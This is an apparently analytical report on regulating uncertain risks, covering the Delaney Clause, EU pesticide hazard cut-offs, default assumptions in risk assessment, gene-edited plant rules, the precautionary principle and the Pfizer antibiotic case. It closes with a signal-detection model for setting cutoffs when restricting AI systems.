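### The Delaney Clause

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required manufacturers to show that an additive was safe before they sold it. Under the amendment's Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe if it induces cancer in humans or animals. Congress enacted a matching clause for colourings in 1960. A finding of cancer in people or in suitable animal tests leads to a ban, regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains that the ban applies even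 if only animals have developed cancer and the probability of human harm is low or nil.

The Delaney Clause, which bars food additives found to cause cancer in humans or animals, was easier to defend in 1958, when it was enacted, than it later became. Scientists at the time could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, knew of few carcinogens in food, and could not detect small traces. As instruments improved and laboratories tested more substances, the unchanged clause came to cover smaller and smaller risks.

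In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin under the Delaney Clause, after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in male rats fed large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. That year Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which required a warning label and suspended any ban for 18 months, a suspension Congress repeatedly renewed. Researchers later traced the tumours to a process in rat urine that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

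The saccharin exemption spared the country a ban based on what now looks like a false alarm, but Congress did not know that in 1977. It acted because millions of people wanted saccharin. An obscure preservative with identical rat data would not have had that support, so a rule meant to treat all additives alike ended up favouring the one with the most customers. Because the agency had no power to make an exception, the lobbying moved to Congress.

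Officials also tried to read an exception into the clause. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court stopped the FDA from approving two cosmetic dyes, although the agency's worst-case estimate of the lifetime cancer risk was one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then lost a similar case over pesticides. A separate part of the statute governed residues on raw crops and let the agency weigh risks against benefits. But processing can concentrate a residue, and LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly* reports that this happened with four pesticides in foods such as raisins and oils. Once the residue exceeded the level allowed on the raw crop, the law treated it as a food additive. According to ELR's *Les v. Reilly*, the EPA had approved these uses before there was evidence that the four pesticides caused cancer. In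 1988 it found that they did, but it refused to withdraw its approval because it considered the risk negligible. Kathleen Les and others sued, and in July 1992 the Ninth Circuit held that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks.

Anyone who had read the statute could have predicted the ruling, but it was much harder to defend as risk policy. The same pesticide could be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins. In 1987, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had already described the "Delaney paradox", in which the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more dangerous one. Sunstein later made the same point about substitutes in general.

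Congress ended the paradox with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. The Act instead required "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result from a person's total exposure to the residue, in both raw and processed food. It also required the EPA to apply an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe. Congress had replaced a bright line with a standard backed by a default assumption. The new standard was more flexible and less predictable than the old ban, but it also tightened the law on raw food.

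The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its authorisation of the colouring Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law". FoodNavigator's *FDA removes Red No. 3 authorization, tees up mandatory reformulations* (2025) traces the decision to a 2022 petition from 24 organisations, which cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after eating large amounts of the dye. But the agency said, in a statement quoted in HarrisMartin's *FDA Revokes Authorization for the Use of FD&C Red No. 3*, that the rats' cancer arose in a way that "does not occur in humans", and that people typically consume far less of the dye than the rats did. Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) reports that food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye and drug makers until 18 January 2028, and that other countries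 still allow some uses.

If the FDA is right that Red No. 3 causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, the Delaney Clause obliged it to act on a false alarm. The delay is just as much a problem for defenders of bright-line rules. The agency ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of cancer in rats, so a sweet manufacturer could have predicted then that a food ban would have to follow, but not that it would take 35 years. Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025) mentions widespread criticism of the delay, and California had banned the dye in the meantime. The clause determined the outcome, but the date depended on who petitioned and how quickly officials replied. A legislature that wants firms to be able to plan also needs to set deadlines for applying the rule.

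### Hazard cut-offs for pesticides

The European Union uses similar bright lines for pesticides, under Regulation 1107/2009. The rules cover active substances, the ingredients that act on the pest. An active substance with certain hazardous properties can't normally gain approval, however carefully farmers would use it. These are the main cut-offs:

| Property | Cut-off | Exception for negligible exposure |
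|---|---|---|
| Causes heritable mutations | Known or presumed in humans (category 1A or 1B) | No |
| Causes cancer | Known or presumed in humans (category 1A or 1B) | Yes |
| Harms reproduction | Known or presumed in humans (category 1A or 1B) | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones | May harm humans as a result | Yes |
| Very persistent and very bioaccumulative | For example, a soil half-life above 180 days and a concentration in aquatic organisms over 5,000 times that in the water | No |

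"Negligible" covers only use in closed systems or other conditions that exclude human contact, with residues in food no higher than a default limit, generally 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Another provision lets the European Union approve some of the excluded substances for up to five years when nothing else can contain a serious danger to plant health.

An annex to the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets out the usual sequence of a risk assessment. Assessors identify and characterise the hazard, estimate exposure, and then combine the magnitude of each possible harm with its likelihood. Under a hazard cut-off, the assessment largely stops once the hazard has been identified and characterised.

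A risk assessor might require human exposure to a pesticide to be at least 100 times lower than the highest dose that had no effect in animals. Hypothetical pesticide A is a presumed carcinogen, but exposure is 10,000 times lower than that dose. Hypothetical pesticide B has no hazard classification, but exposure is only 50 times lower. Under the assessor's rule alone, A would pass and B would fail. Under the European system, A would fail the hazard cut-off unless its use met the narrow test of negligible exposure. B would pass the cut-offs but still be refused, because they add grounds for refusal without replacing the risk assessment.

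The best argument for stopping an assessment at hazard, before estimating exposure, is that exposure depends on how people behave. An assessor may assume that farm workers wear gloves and spray only on calm days, but nobody can check that on every farm. Hazard is a property of the molecule, so a company can test for it early and abandon a bad candidate before paying for field trials. However, farmers lose some products that they could have used safely, and the alternatives may be worse in ways that no cut-off covers.

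Applying the cut-offs also requires scientific judgement. A substance judged to be a "presumed" carcinogen (category 1B) is normally banned, while one judged to be only a "suspected" carcinogen (category 2) normally is not. A company can predict the consequences of a classification with near certainty, but may find the classification itself much harder to predict. In 2015, for example, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The European Chemicals Agency, which advises on the Union's classifications, concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen, and in 2023 the Union renewed its approval for ten years.

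### What default assumptions do

Regulators who assess risk soon run out of data. Toxicologists often test a chemical on groups of about 50 animals. If the chemical gives 1 per cent of rats a tumour, the chance that a group of 50 includes at least one rat with a tumour is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If the risk is one in a million, a laboratory would need about 3 million rats to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one tumour. Laboratories therefore use high doses, and assessors must estimate the risk at the much lower doses that people receive.

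Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10 per cent of rats at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and people take in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day. If risk is proportional to dose, the human risk is 0.1 × 0.001/100, or one in a million. If the chemical is harmless below some dose, the human risk may be zero. The rat experiment is consistent with both possibilities, and better data could take decades to get.

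*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 National Research Council report, identified dozens of points in a cancer risk assessment where the evidence is inconclusive and the assessor has to choose between plausible assumptions. Without guidelines, two competent assessors could choose differently and reach very different estimates for the same chemical, or an assessor could choose assumptions that produce a preferred result. The report recommended that agencies publish guidelines for these choices, while allowing exceptions when evidence shows that a particular chemical differs from the general case.

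In a system of default assumptions, regulators apply each assumption where evidence is missing, unless stated conditions for departing from it are met. Two of the EPA's best-known defaults are that a substance that causes cancer in animals can cause it in humans, and that at low doses the risk is proportional to the dose. Both make regulators less likely to miss a real hazard but more likely to raise false alarms.

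*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a second committee's review of the EPA's practice, supported continuing to use defaults but found that the agency had not always made clear what they were or when it would depart from them. It recommended that the EPA identify each default, give the scientific and policy reasons for it, and publish criteria for departing from it. The committee members could not agree on how demanding those criteria should be. One appendix argued for keeping protective defaults as long as they remained plausible, and another for making the fullest use of the available science, even where this lowered the estimate of risk.

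In 1991 the EPA published criteria for deciding when kidney tumours in male rats can be disregarded in assessing a chemical's risk to humans. Some chemicals cause these tumours through a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and humans do not. Before disregarding the tumours, an assessor needs evidence of an excess of droplets in certain kidney cells, the presence of that protein in the droplets, and further stages of the characteristic damage. A manufacturer can use this list to decide which experiments to commission.

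The evidence on Red No. 3 is broadly similar, because the tumours occurred in male rats through a mechanism that humans lack. Such evidence can clear a chemical under a default assumption, but it has no effect under the Delaney Clause.

The conditions for departing from the default were less clear for chloroform in drinking water. In 1998 the EPA considered a health goal of 300 parts per billion, because new evidence suggested that low doses were harmless. Later that year it kept the goal at zero, in line with the default. A federal court overturned that decision in 2000 because the law required the agency to use the best available science, and in 2006 the agency settled on 70. A water company planning ahead would have faced three different figures in eight years, mainly because nobody had decided beforehand how much evidence would displace the default.

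How hard it is to depart from a default therefore determines how flexible the system is. A default that no evidence can displace is a bright line, while one that any respectable argument can displace is only a starting point for case-by-case judgement. A published list of findings that justify a departure falls in between. In the earlier illustration, it reduces the misfit v but adds some of the officials' scatter s. Such a list favours chemicals whose makers can pay for the studies. An old, cheap chemical that many firms sell may stay under the default because none of them wants to fund research that would help its competitors.

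### Fixed lines that release products

A legislature can also use a bright line to let products onto the market rather than keep them off, as the European Union does in its new regulation on gene-edited plants. The regulation covers plants that breeders have altered at chosen points in the genome, or to which they have added genes from the same or a crossable species. In 2018 the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms applied to newer methods of mutagenesis. A 2021 European Commission study concluded that the law's requirements could be disproportionate for such plants, some of which no laboratory can tell apart from conventionally bred ones.

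The European Union's regulation divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are free of the rules on genetically modified organisms, while category 2 plants still need authorisation based on a risk assessment. For plants with targeted changes to their own DNA, the main limits for category 1 are:

| Feature | Limit |
|---|---|
| DNA letters (nucleotides) replaced or inserted in one change | 20 |
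| Nucleotides deleted | None |
| Changes in each protein-coding sequence | 3, not counting introns and regulatory sequences |
| Changes in the whole plant | 20 for each copy of the genome |
| Intended tolerance to herbicides or production of a known insecticide | Not allowed |

The last numerical limit allows 40 changes in maize, which has two copies of its genome, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six. Longer stretches of DNA can qualify if they come from the breeders' ordinary gene pool and do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, or if the resulting combination already occurs in that gene pool. Officials verify that a plant meets the criteria without assessing its risks, and the preamble cites legal certainty as the reason for setting out the criteria. A breeder can check most of the criteria by sequencing the plant before any field trial. Officials can't use the verification procedure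 to demand extra safety studies of a category 1 plant because it is unpopular.

Opponents object to counting altered nucleotides. The newspaper taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* reports the argument of Gerd Winter, a specialist in European law, that the count is misleading because small changes can greatly affect how a plant functions. He is right that the count is a poor measure of danger, since a single altered nucleotide can disable a gene while an insertion of 21 might do nothing. The legislature's defence is that the count measures whether nature or conventional breeding could have produced the same plant. Conventional plants with equally large effects escape these rules, so treating equivalent edited plants the same way is consistent. That defence depends on conventional breeding being an acceptable baseline, and it offers little reason for setting the limit at exactly 20. Legislators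 also seem not to have trusted the count entirely, since they barred herbicide tolerance and insecticides from category 1.

The regulation is law but does not yet apply to breeders' products. According to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026), the European Parliament adopted it by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions. According to the European Commission, it enters into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, the plants remain under the existing rules on genetically modified organisms. The Commission must also adopt acts on what applicants have to submit and how officials verify it.

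Slovakia has challenged the regulation in the Court of Justice, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. An alliance of eight companies and four farming associations has asked the General Court to annul it, partly because the alliance expects pollen from category 1 plants to spread into conventional and organic crops. A breeder can already tell which category a new plant would probably fall into, but can't be sure that the categories will survive until July 2028.

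## Case-by-case judgement under procedural duties

The European Union took years to agree on two categories for one kind of plant, and the courts may still overturn them. Advocates of case-by-case judgement think that regulators facing an unfamiliar threat rarely have that much time, and that categories set early will rest on guesses about which properties matter. They would instead have the law guard against arbitrary decisions by requiring officials to consult scientists, compare alternatives, give reasons and review their decisions when the evidence changes.

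Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that precaution matters more as a process of inquiry and deliberation than as a decision rule. Precaution gives officials a reason to intervene but leaves them to choose the measure, such as a label, a licence, monitoring or a liability scheme. He grants that words like "serious" and "irreversible" can't settle a case by themselves, but says the same is true of proportionality and cost-effectiveness, which agencies apply with the help of more detailed methods.

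Stirling also denies that precaution stifles innovation. He argues that restricting one technology helps its rivals, as limits on nuclear power help renewable energy. This is a good argument where a rival exists, but in 1977 saccharin had no rival among artificial sweeteners.

### The Commission's guidelines

In April 1999 the Council, in which the Union's national governments meet, asked for clear guidelines on applying the precautionary principle. The European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). At the time the treaty mentioned the principle only once, for the environment, and did not define it. The Commission argued that this need not cause legal uncertainty, because officials and courts would work out the meaning in practice, as they do with proportionality. Its guidelines, which do not change the law, take officials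 through three stages.

Officials first identify the possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as completely as the data allow, noting the uncertainty at each step. A minority opinion counts if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. The Commission distinguished the precautionary principle from the caution that scientists already build into their work through safety factors and other default assumptions. The principle is for cases where those methods fail because scientists suspect a causal link but have no data from which to extrapolate.

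In the second stage, officials decide whether to act. The Commission called this decision "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Officials should consider what might happen if they do nothing, but they may still do nothing, or only fund research or warn the public.

If officials do act, the measure has to meet six standards. Each constrains them while leaving them something to decide:

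| Standard | What it requires | What officials still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk | The level of protection |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable situations get the same treatment, unless there are objective grounds for a difference | Which situations are comparable |
| Consistency | The measure resembles those in equivalent areas where the data are complete | Which areas are equivalent |
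| Costs and benefits | Officials compare action with inaction, in the short and long term | How to weigh non-economic effects, with health ahead of money |
| Review | Officials re-examine the measure as the science develops | When to do so |
| Evidence | Officials can make someone responsible for producing the missing data | Whether that should be the manufacturer |

How much proportionality constrains officials depends on the level of protection they have chosen, though it looks like the strictest of these duties. In an invented example, a solvent is leaking into wells. Filters at the factories would keep it below 1 microgram per litre, and a ban would keep it below 0.1. If the government has chosen 1 microgram, a ban is disproportionate because the filters are enough, but if it has chosen 0.1, the ban is necessary. A manufacturer that knows the chosen level can therefore make a good guess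 at the response, but it can predict very little if officials choose the level while they are considering the solvent.

The Commission's position on the burden of proof is also weaker than the Wingspread signatories wanted. Medicines, pesticides and food additives already need approval before sale, so their makers must produce the evidence. For other products, the Commission would let officials shift the burden to the manufacturer case by case, but it refused to make this a general rule.

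International trade law requires governments to review some precautionary restrictions. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government that lacks sufficient evidence may restrict a product only provisionally. It must rely on the information available, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The organisation's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, held that a government breaks the agreement if it fails any one of these requirements, and that what counts as a reasonable time depends on the case. The Commission took "provisional" to refer to the state of the science rather than a date, so a restriction can last as long as the research remains inconclusive. On that reading, a firm waiting for a review is not much better off than the makers of Red No. 3, who waited 35 years for a decision that the law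 had already determined.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in pig feed

Guidelines bind officials only if somebody can enforce them. The leading example is virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. From the 1970s, many scientists warned that bacteria in farm animals could become resistant to such drugs and pass the resistance on to people, for whom related medicines might then stop working. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, reports that the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop the practice, immediately or gradually, although nobody had proved the link to resistance in humans.

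Denmark had already taken its own measures against virginiamycin and sent its evidence to the Union's scientific committee on animal feed. The committee found the evidence insufficient to show a risk and did not advise withdrawing the drug. In December 1998 the Council banned it anyway, along with three other antibiotics, and left four more on the market.

Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (the Union's lower court) to annul the ban. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, on the ground that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health (Court of First Instance, *Press Release No 48/99*, 1999). Pfizer argued that the Council had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and had acted from political expediency instead of scientific analysis. According to the United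 Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the company also claimed that the Council had failed in its duty to state reasons and had frustrated Pfizer's legitimate expectations.

The court rejected every claim in September 2002. The ban was older than the Communication, but the judges largely endorsed the Commission's principles and turned several of them into duties that a court can check:

- The authority needs more than conjecture. The available science must give adequate support to the risk, even if it does not prove that the risk is real or how large it is.
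- Before acting, the authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows, from experts who meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency.
- The authority may reject its scientific committee's conclusion, but only after a careful and impartial examination of all the relevant aspects of the case, including the committee's reasoning. It must also explain the departure at a comparable scientific level.

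The court called a risk with no scientific support "purely hypothetical", a category that roughly matches the "speculative" class in the German study of herbicide-resistant crops. The risk from virginiamycin had more scientific support, so the Council could act on it.

The judges left the most important choices to the Council. A public authority decides what level of risk is unacceptable, taking into account how severe, persistent and reversible the harm might be. It also decides whether to act at once or wait for better research. In technically complex matters, a court does not replace the authority's view of the facts with its own. It intervenes only if the authority has made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion.

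Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, lost a parallel case on the same day. The Council had not asked the committee about bacitracin zinc. The court accepted this because the Council already had research on other antibiotics of the same class and had excluded from feed the products that doctors also used in human medicine. Excluding those products comes close to a bright-line rule. It is easier for a company to find out whether doctors use its antibiotic than to predict whether the Council will agree with a scientific committee.

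*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the two judgments, regards the review as thorough enough to prevent abuse of the principle. Pfizer's case is weak evidence for this, since the company lost on every point. A better example is the Artegodan case of November 2002, in which the same court, the Court of First Instance, annulled Commission decisions withdrawing several medicines from the market. It held that the Commission had no power to take the decisions, and that they would have failed anyway because the legal condition for withdrawing a medicine for lack of efficacy was not met. In its view, the authorities had to reassess a medicine when new data raised doubts about it. So a company can win, but Artegodan depended on a specific condition in medicines law that the Council did not face when it banned virginiamycin.

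### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

The Commission placed the precautionary principle in risk management, after the scientists have reported. Stirling thinks this is too late, because a risk assessment may already have hidden the uncertainty that calls for precaution. An assessor who multiplies the size of each harm by its probability needs to know both. Stirling separates the cases according to which of the two is missing:

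| State of knowledge | Outcomes | Probabilities | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Agreed | Known | Conventional risk assessment |
| Uncertainty | Agreed | Not known | Several scenarios, and tests of how far the answer depends on assumptions |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | May be known | Deliberation with the people affected |
| Ignorance | Not fully known | Not known | Monitoring, and options that are reversible and diverse |

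Stirling's "uncertainty" is what decision theorists call deep uncertainty. Ambiguity, the new idea here, arises when people disagree about how to describe, measure or rank the outcomes, and it can persist even after the outcomes have occurred. With virginiamycin, people could have agreed on how often resistant bacteria pass from pigs to farmers and still disagreed about whether that is a harm in itself or becomes one only when a patient's treatment fails. More measurements of bacteria would not resolve the disagreement. Stirling notes that in practice the four states usually occur together.

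He supports the point about ambiguity with a result from rational choice theory, which he takes to show that looking for a single ranking of outcomes is irrational in a society with divergent values. That claim is too strong. The best-known result of this kind, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but it does not show that every combined ranking is irrational. The theorem applies to citizens' panels as much as to cost-benefit analysts, since a panel that recommends one option must somehow have settled its members' differences.

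Stirling's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Drawing on a European Environment Agency study of past failures, he lists 17 features of a precautionary appraisal, several of which apply to antibiotics in feed. Appraisers should examine a wide range of uncertainties, as early work on these drugs did but later work did not. They should expect people to break the rules; many farmers misused the drugs. They should also question the claimed benefits, compare substitutes and look for gaps in what the specialists know. Stirling admits that this takes more money, time and attention than an ordinary risk assessment, so he would not require it for every product.

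### Sorting threats before appraising them

In 2004 Stirling and two colleagues, the sociologist Ortwin Renn and the chemist Ulrich Müller-Herold, described a way to decide which products need the fuller treatment. Their paper, *The precautionary principle*, shares its title with the philosophical paper on decision tables but is a separate work. Officials first screen each threat, then appraise it by a suitable method, and only then choose a measure. The screening consists of questions asked in order:

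| Screening question | Route if the answer is yes | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat definitely serious? | Presumption of prevention | Others join in if someone claims an overriding benefit |
| Is it scientifically uncertain? | Precautionary appraisal | Outside experts and stakeholder groups |
| Is it complex or large in scale? | Extended risk assessment | External specialists |
| Is it ambiguous? | Discursive process | Stakeholders and affected citizens |
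| None of these | Standard risk assessment | The agency's own staff |

Officials can assign different aspects of one product to different forms of appraisal, and can reassign a product if a new problem appears. Virginiamycin would probably have gone to precautionary appraisal, where those who want to use the product bear the burden of persuasion and officials also examine alternatives.

Renn and colleagues hoped that this scheme would make regulation more consistent and predictable. It helps at the two extremes, where a firm whose product clearly poses a serious threat can expect a ban or restriction, and one whose product raises no difficulty can expect approval. But the other three routes carry no presumption about the result. A firm on one of them knows who will examine its product and how, which helps with its budget and timetable, but it doesn't know whether it will be able to sell the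 product.

The team tested the screening stage on organic chemicals that might cause harm on a global scale, using two filters. The first combined how long a chemical lasts with how far it travels, and the second combined how long it lasts with its tendency to build up in fat. Each filter graded its two properties as low, medium or high. It marked a chemical red if one property was high and the other at least medium, green if one was low and the other no more than medium, and yellow otherwise. For example, the first filter counted a half-life above 50 days as high and a range between 340 and 8,600 kilometres as medium. A chemical with a half-life of 60 days and a range of 1,000 kilometres would therefore be red, but with a range of 300 kilometres it would be yellow.

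The sample consisted of 35 chemicals that American industry produced in large volumes and 44 that appear in the international agreements on ozone, climate and persistent pollutants. All 44 got at least one red mark. None of the 35 high-volume chemicals got a red mark, and 30 of them got two green marks.

The team tested the cut-offs on the same chemicals it had used to choose them. An algorithm searched for values that separated the two groups, so the result shows that such values exist but not that they would catch other dangerous chemicals. The filters do help firms, because a chemist could apply fixed thresholds to estimates for a molecule that has not yet been made. They are the part of the scheme that firms can predict best because they leave the least to judgement.

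### Official advice to keep the principle open

Two more recent guides also recommend flexibility. In one, published in 2023, the OECD describes the precautionary principle as "not a prescribed formula" but a flexible aid that helps officials take uncertainty seriously and avoid reckless choices. Its strongest example is nuclear power, which opponents in the early 1990s resisted on precautionary grounds because of the danger of accidents and the unknown long-term risks of waste. The OECD asks whether precaution might now favour keeping the reactors, given what scientists have since learned about climate change. If a legislature had made the earlier view a fixed rule, it would have had to repeal that rule before its officials could consider the question.

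The same OECD report found that governments apply the principle with a high degree of discretion, often in heavily politicised decisions, and that researchers struggle to find systematic patterns even within a single country. This should worry supporters of flexibility. Decisions would vary somewhat if officials were fitting them to different risks, but a company can't tell from outside whether a surprising decision reflects the facts of its case or current politics.

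The EU-funded RECIPES project, which studied how to reconcile precaution with innovation, reached a similar position. In *Guidance on the application of the precautionary principle in the EU*, Oldervoll, Asenova and colleagues (2022) describe the principle's openness and flexibility as perhaps its core strength. They accept that it gives policymakers more discretion than ordinary risk management does. They recommend using it both as a safeguard, to justify early action against uncertain risks, and as a compass, to guide research while a technology is still taking shape. Like Stirling, they want precaution to begin when officials define the problem, and workers, consumers and local people to contribute what they know.

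Oldervoll and colleagues also report that some stakeholders fear haphazard use of the principle will discourage innovation, while others fear its scope will be too narrow to prevent serious harm. Using precaution as a compass could help with the first problem if developers learn of a concern while they can still change the design cheaply. However, a discussion at that stage is not binding, so the regulator can still reach a different view once the product is finished.

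### Hidden judgements and the duty to give reasons

Grellette, Ramsay and Roberts, in *How the Precautionary Principle Hinders Regulatory Engagement*, see the openness that these guides value as a defect. They start from a version of the principle that calls for precautions when people fear damage of a certain extent and have only limited knowledge of its probability. Like Turner and Hartzell, they object that this wording leaves key terms undefined. Anyone who invokes the principle has to decide what those terms mean, and Grellette and colleagues argue that people rarely state these decisions and may not even notice making them. Two people can therefore agree on "precaution" but mean different things by it.

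Suppose, for example, that two officials regulating virginiamycin both say they support a precautionary approach. One thinks resistant bacteria in pigs are already damage, while the other counts only patients whose treatment fails. They discover the disagreement only when one proposes a ban. A pharmaceutical company that heard both endorse the principle would have learned almost nothing about whether its drug would be banned.

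Supporters of case-by-case judgement can reply that the law requires authorities to explain such judgements openly. The treaties require the Union's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and under *Pfizer* an authority that departs from its scientists' advice must explain why. An official who must write down why the evidence is sufficient will find it harder to leave "sufficient" undefined. Stirling adds that conventional risk assessment also contains hidden judgements, for example about how to compare different kinds of harm, so replacing precaution with risk assessment would not remove hidden judgements.

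The reply works best where an independent body has already published a contrary opinion, as the feed committee had. The Council had a specific argument to answer, and Pfizer could compare the two. Where no such opinion exists, officials can satisfy the duty with an account that mentions the evidence and omits the value judgement. A court that looks only for manifest errors is unlikely to notice the omission. Since Grellette and colleagues recommend greater transparency, their objection is a reason to strengthen the duty. The duty could, for instance, require an authority to state what it counted as damage and what evidence would have changed its decision.

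### Foreseeing a decision and explaining it

Giving reasons for a decision can make it easier to understand without making it easier to predict. In the autumn of 1998, the World Health Organization wanted farmers to stop using antibiotics such as virginiamycin and Denmark had already acted, but the Union's own committee saw no sufficient case against virginiamycin. A lawyer advising Pfizer at the time could not have predicted what the Council would do, even if the Communication and the 2002 judgment had already existed. The court upheld the ban, but it would probably have upheld a decision to wait as well, because it left that choice to the Council.

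Because of these duties, the lawyer could have known that a ban would be unlawful if it was made without any scientific assessment or rested on pure conjecture. This protection matters most to a company with a plainly harmless product. It does little for a company whose product is in real scientific dispute, and those are the products for which officials need the precautionary principle.

Each judgment should make the next decision easier to predict, as the Commission expected in 2000. After *Pfizer*, companies knew that a favourable committee opinion was not enough to keep a product on the market. The law remained vague on other points. *Fact or Fiction*, an article about a 2019 judgment on pesticides, still refers to the "definition (or lack thereof)" of the precautionary principle in EU law. The Council spared four antibiotics in 1998, and a manufacturer might have inferred from its reasons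 that a drug with no use in human medicine could stay in animal feed. The Union nevertheless ended the use of those four as growth promoters in January 2006. Legislators can also repeal a bright-line rule.

The Commission's standard of consistency could do more for predictability than the duty to give reasons, as the earlier illustration of thresholds shows. Suppose the officials in that illustration must now set each threshold halfway between their own estimate and a published figure drawn from past decisions, which is as accurate as the fixed rule. If the two sources of error are independent, the new mean squared error is a quarter of the sum of the earlier two:

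| | Fixed rule | Judgement | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products | 5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Varied products | 17 | 9 | 6.5 |

The compromise is more accurate than either method alone, and it cuts the scatter in officials' decisions from 3 to 1.5. A company that knew the published figure and the right threshold for its product could be 95 per cent sure of approval by staying about 2.5 units on the safe side of the midpoint between the two. Previously, it needed a margin of about 5.

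To get this benefit, regulators would have to publish past decisions in a comparable form and say how much weight those decisions carry. The Communication requires neither. The method also depends on earlier decisions about similar technologies, so it offers least to the maker of an entirely new one.

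## Weighing false alarms against misses

A regulator facing an entirely new technology can still consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do, even with no earlier decisions to follow. Some economists and lawyers would set the trigger for precaution by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a miss, counting both in full. The harm from a false alarm then includes the benefits people lose when a harmless product stays off the market and any new danger the restriction creates. If a legislature publishes the levels of harm it has assumed, a firm can work out how good its evidence of safety must be.

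### From costs to a cutoff

The economist Kim Kaivanto developed a version of this approach for AI in an unrefereed working paper, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). It uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a noisy signal must be before it sets off an alarm. Suppose a regulator tests every new AI system, and harmful systems tend to score higher than harmless ones, though the scores overlap. The regulator restricts any system that scores above a cutoff, which leads to four possible outcomes:

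| | Harmful system | Harmless system |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator restricts it | Correct restriction | False alarm |
| Regulator permits it | Miss | Correct permission |

The cost ratio is the extra cost to society of a false alarm (compared with correctly permitting the system) divided by the extra cost of a miss (compared with correctly restricting it). The regulator also needs a prior probability of harm, which is the share of systems it expects to be harmful before it sees any scores.

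The statistic d′ measures how well the test distinguishes harmful systems from harmless ones. It is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the test is no better than tossing a coin. If d′ is 1, a randomly chosen harmful system outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76 per cent of the time, and if d′ is 3, it does so 98 per cent of the time.

Kaivanto assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If harmless systems average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a harmful system is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely as a harmless one to score x. Expected cost is lowest if the regulator restricts a system whenever that number exceeds the cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds of harmlessness. Taking logarithms gives the cutoff:

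x* = (1/d′) [ln(cost ratio) + ln(prior odds of harmlessness) + d′²/2]

The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's, not Kaivanto's. Suppose 10 per cent of systems are harmful, so the prior odds of harmlessness are 9 to 1.

| | Cutoff | Harmless systems restricted | Harmful systems restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 100 times as costly, d′ = 1 | −1.91 | 97% | 99.8% |
| Miss 100 times as costly, d′ = 3 | 0.70 | 24% | 99% |
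| Equal costs, d′ = 1 | 2.70 | 0.4% | 4% |

The first row is close to a total ban. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict any system whose probability of harm is above about 1 per cent, the same level as in the pesticide example. Every system starts at 10 per cent. Its probability falls below 1 per cent only if it gets a score that is at least 11 times as likely for a harmless system as for a harmful one, and very few systems get such a score on a weak test.

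Suppose the regulator is reviewing 1,000 systems and counts each false alarm as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 100. Restricting every system without a test gives a total loss of 900. The weak test reduces this only to 893, which hardly justifies running it, but the strong test reduces it to 325. Developers and the public therefore both gain much more from a better test than from arguing about the weak one. When only a weak test is available, a legislature that weighs these losses may reasonably choose a simple ban, which is also the easiest rule to predict.

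The calculation also shows why a regulator shouldn't simply adopt the scientific convention of accepting a 5 per cent rate of false alarms. With the weak test, a regulator following that convention would catch only 26 per cent of harmful systems, at a cost of 7,450. Researchers set this rate without considering what a miss would cost society. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for this mismatch between scientific practice and policy needs.

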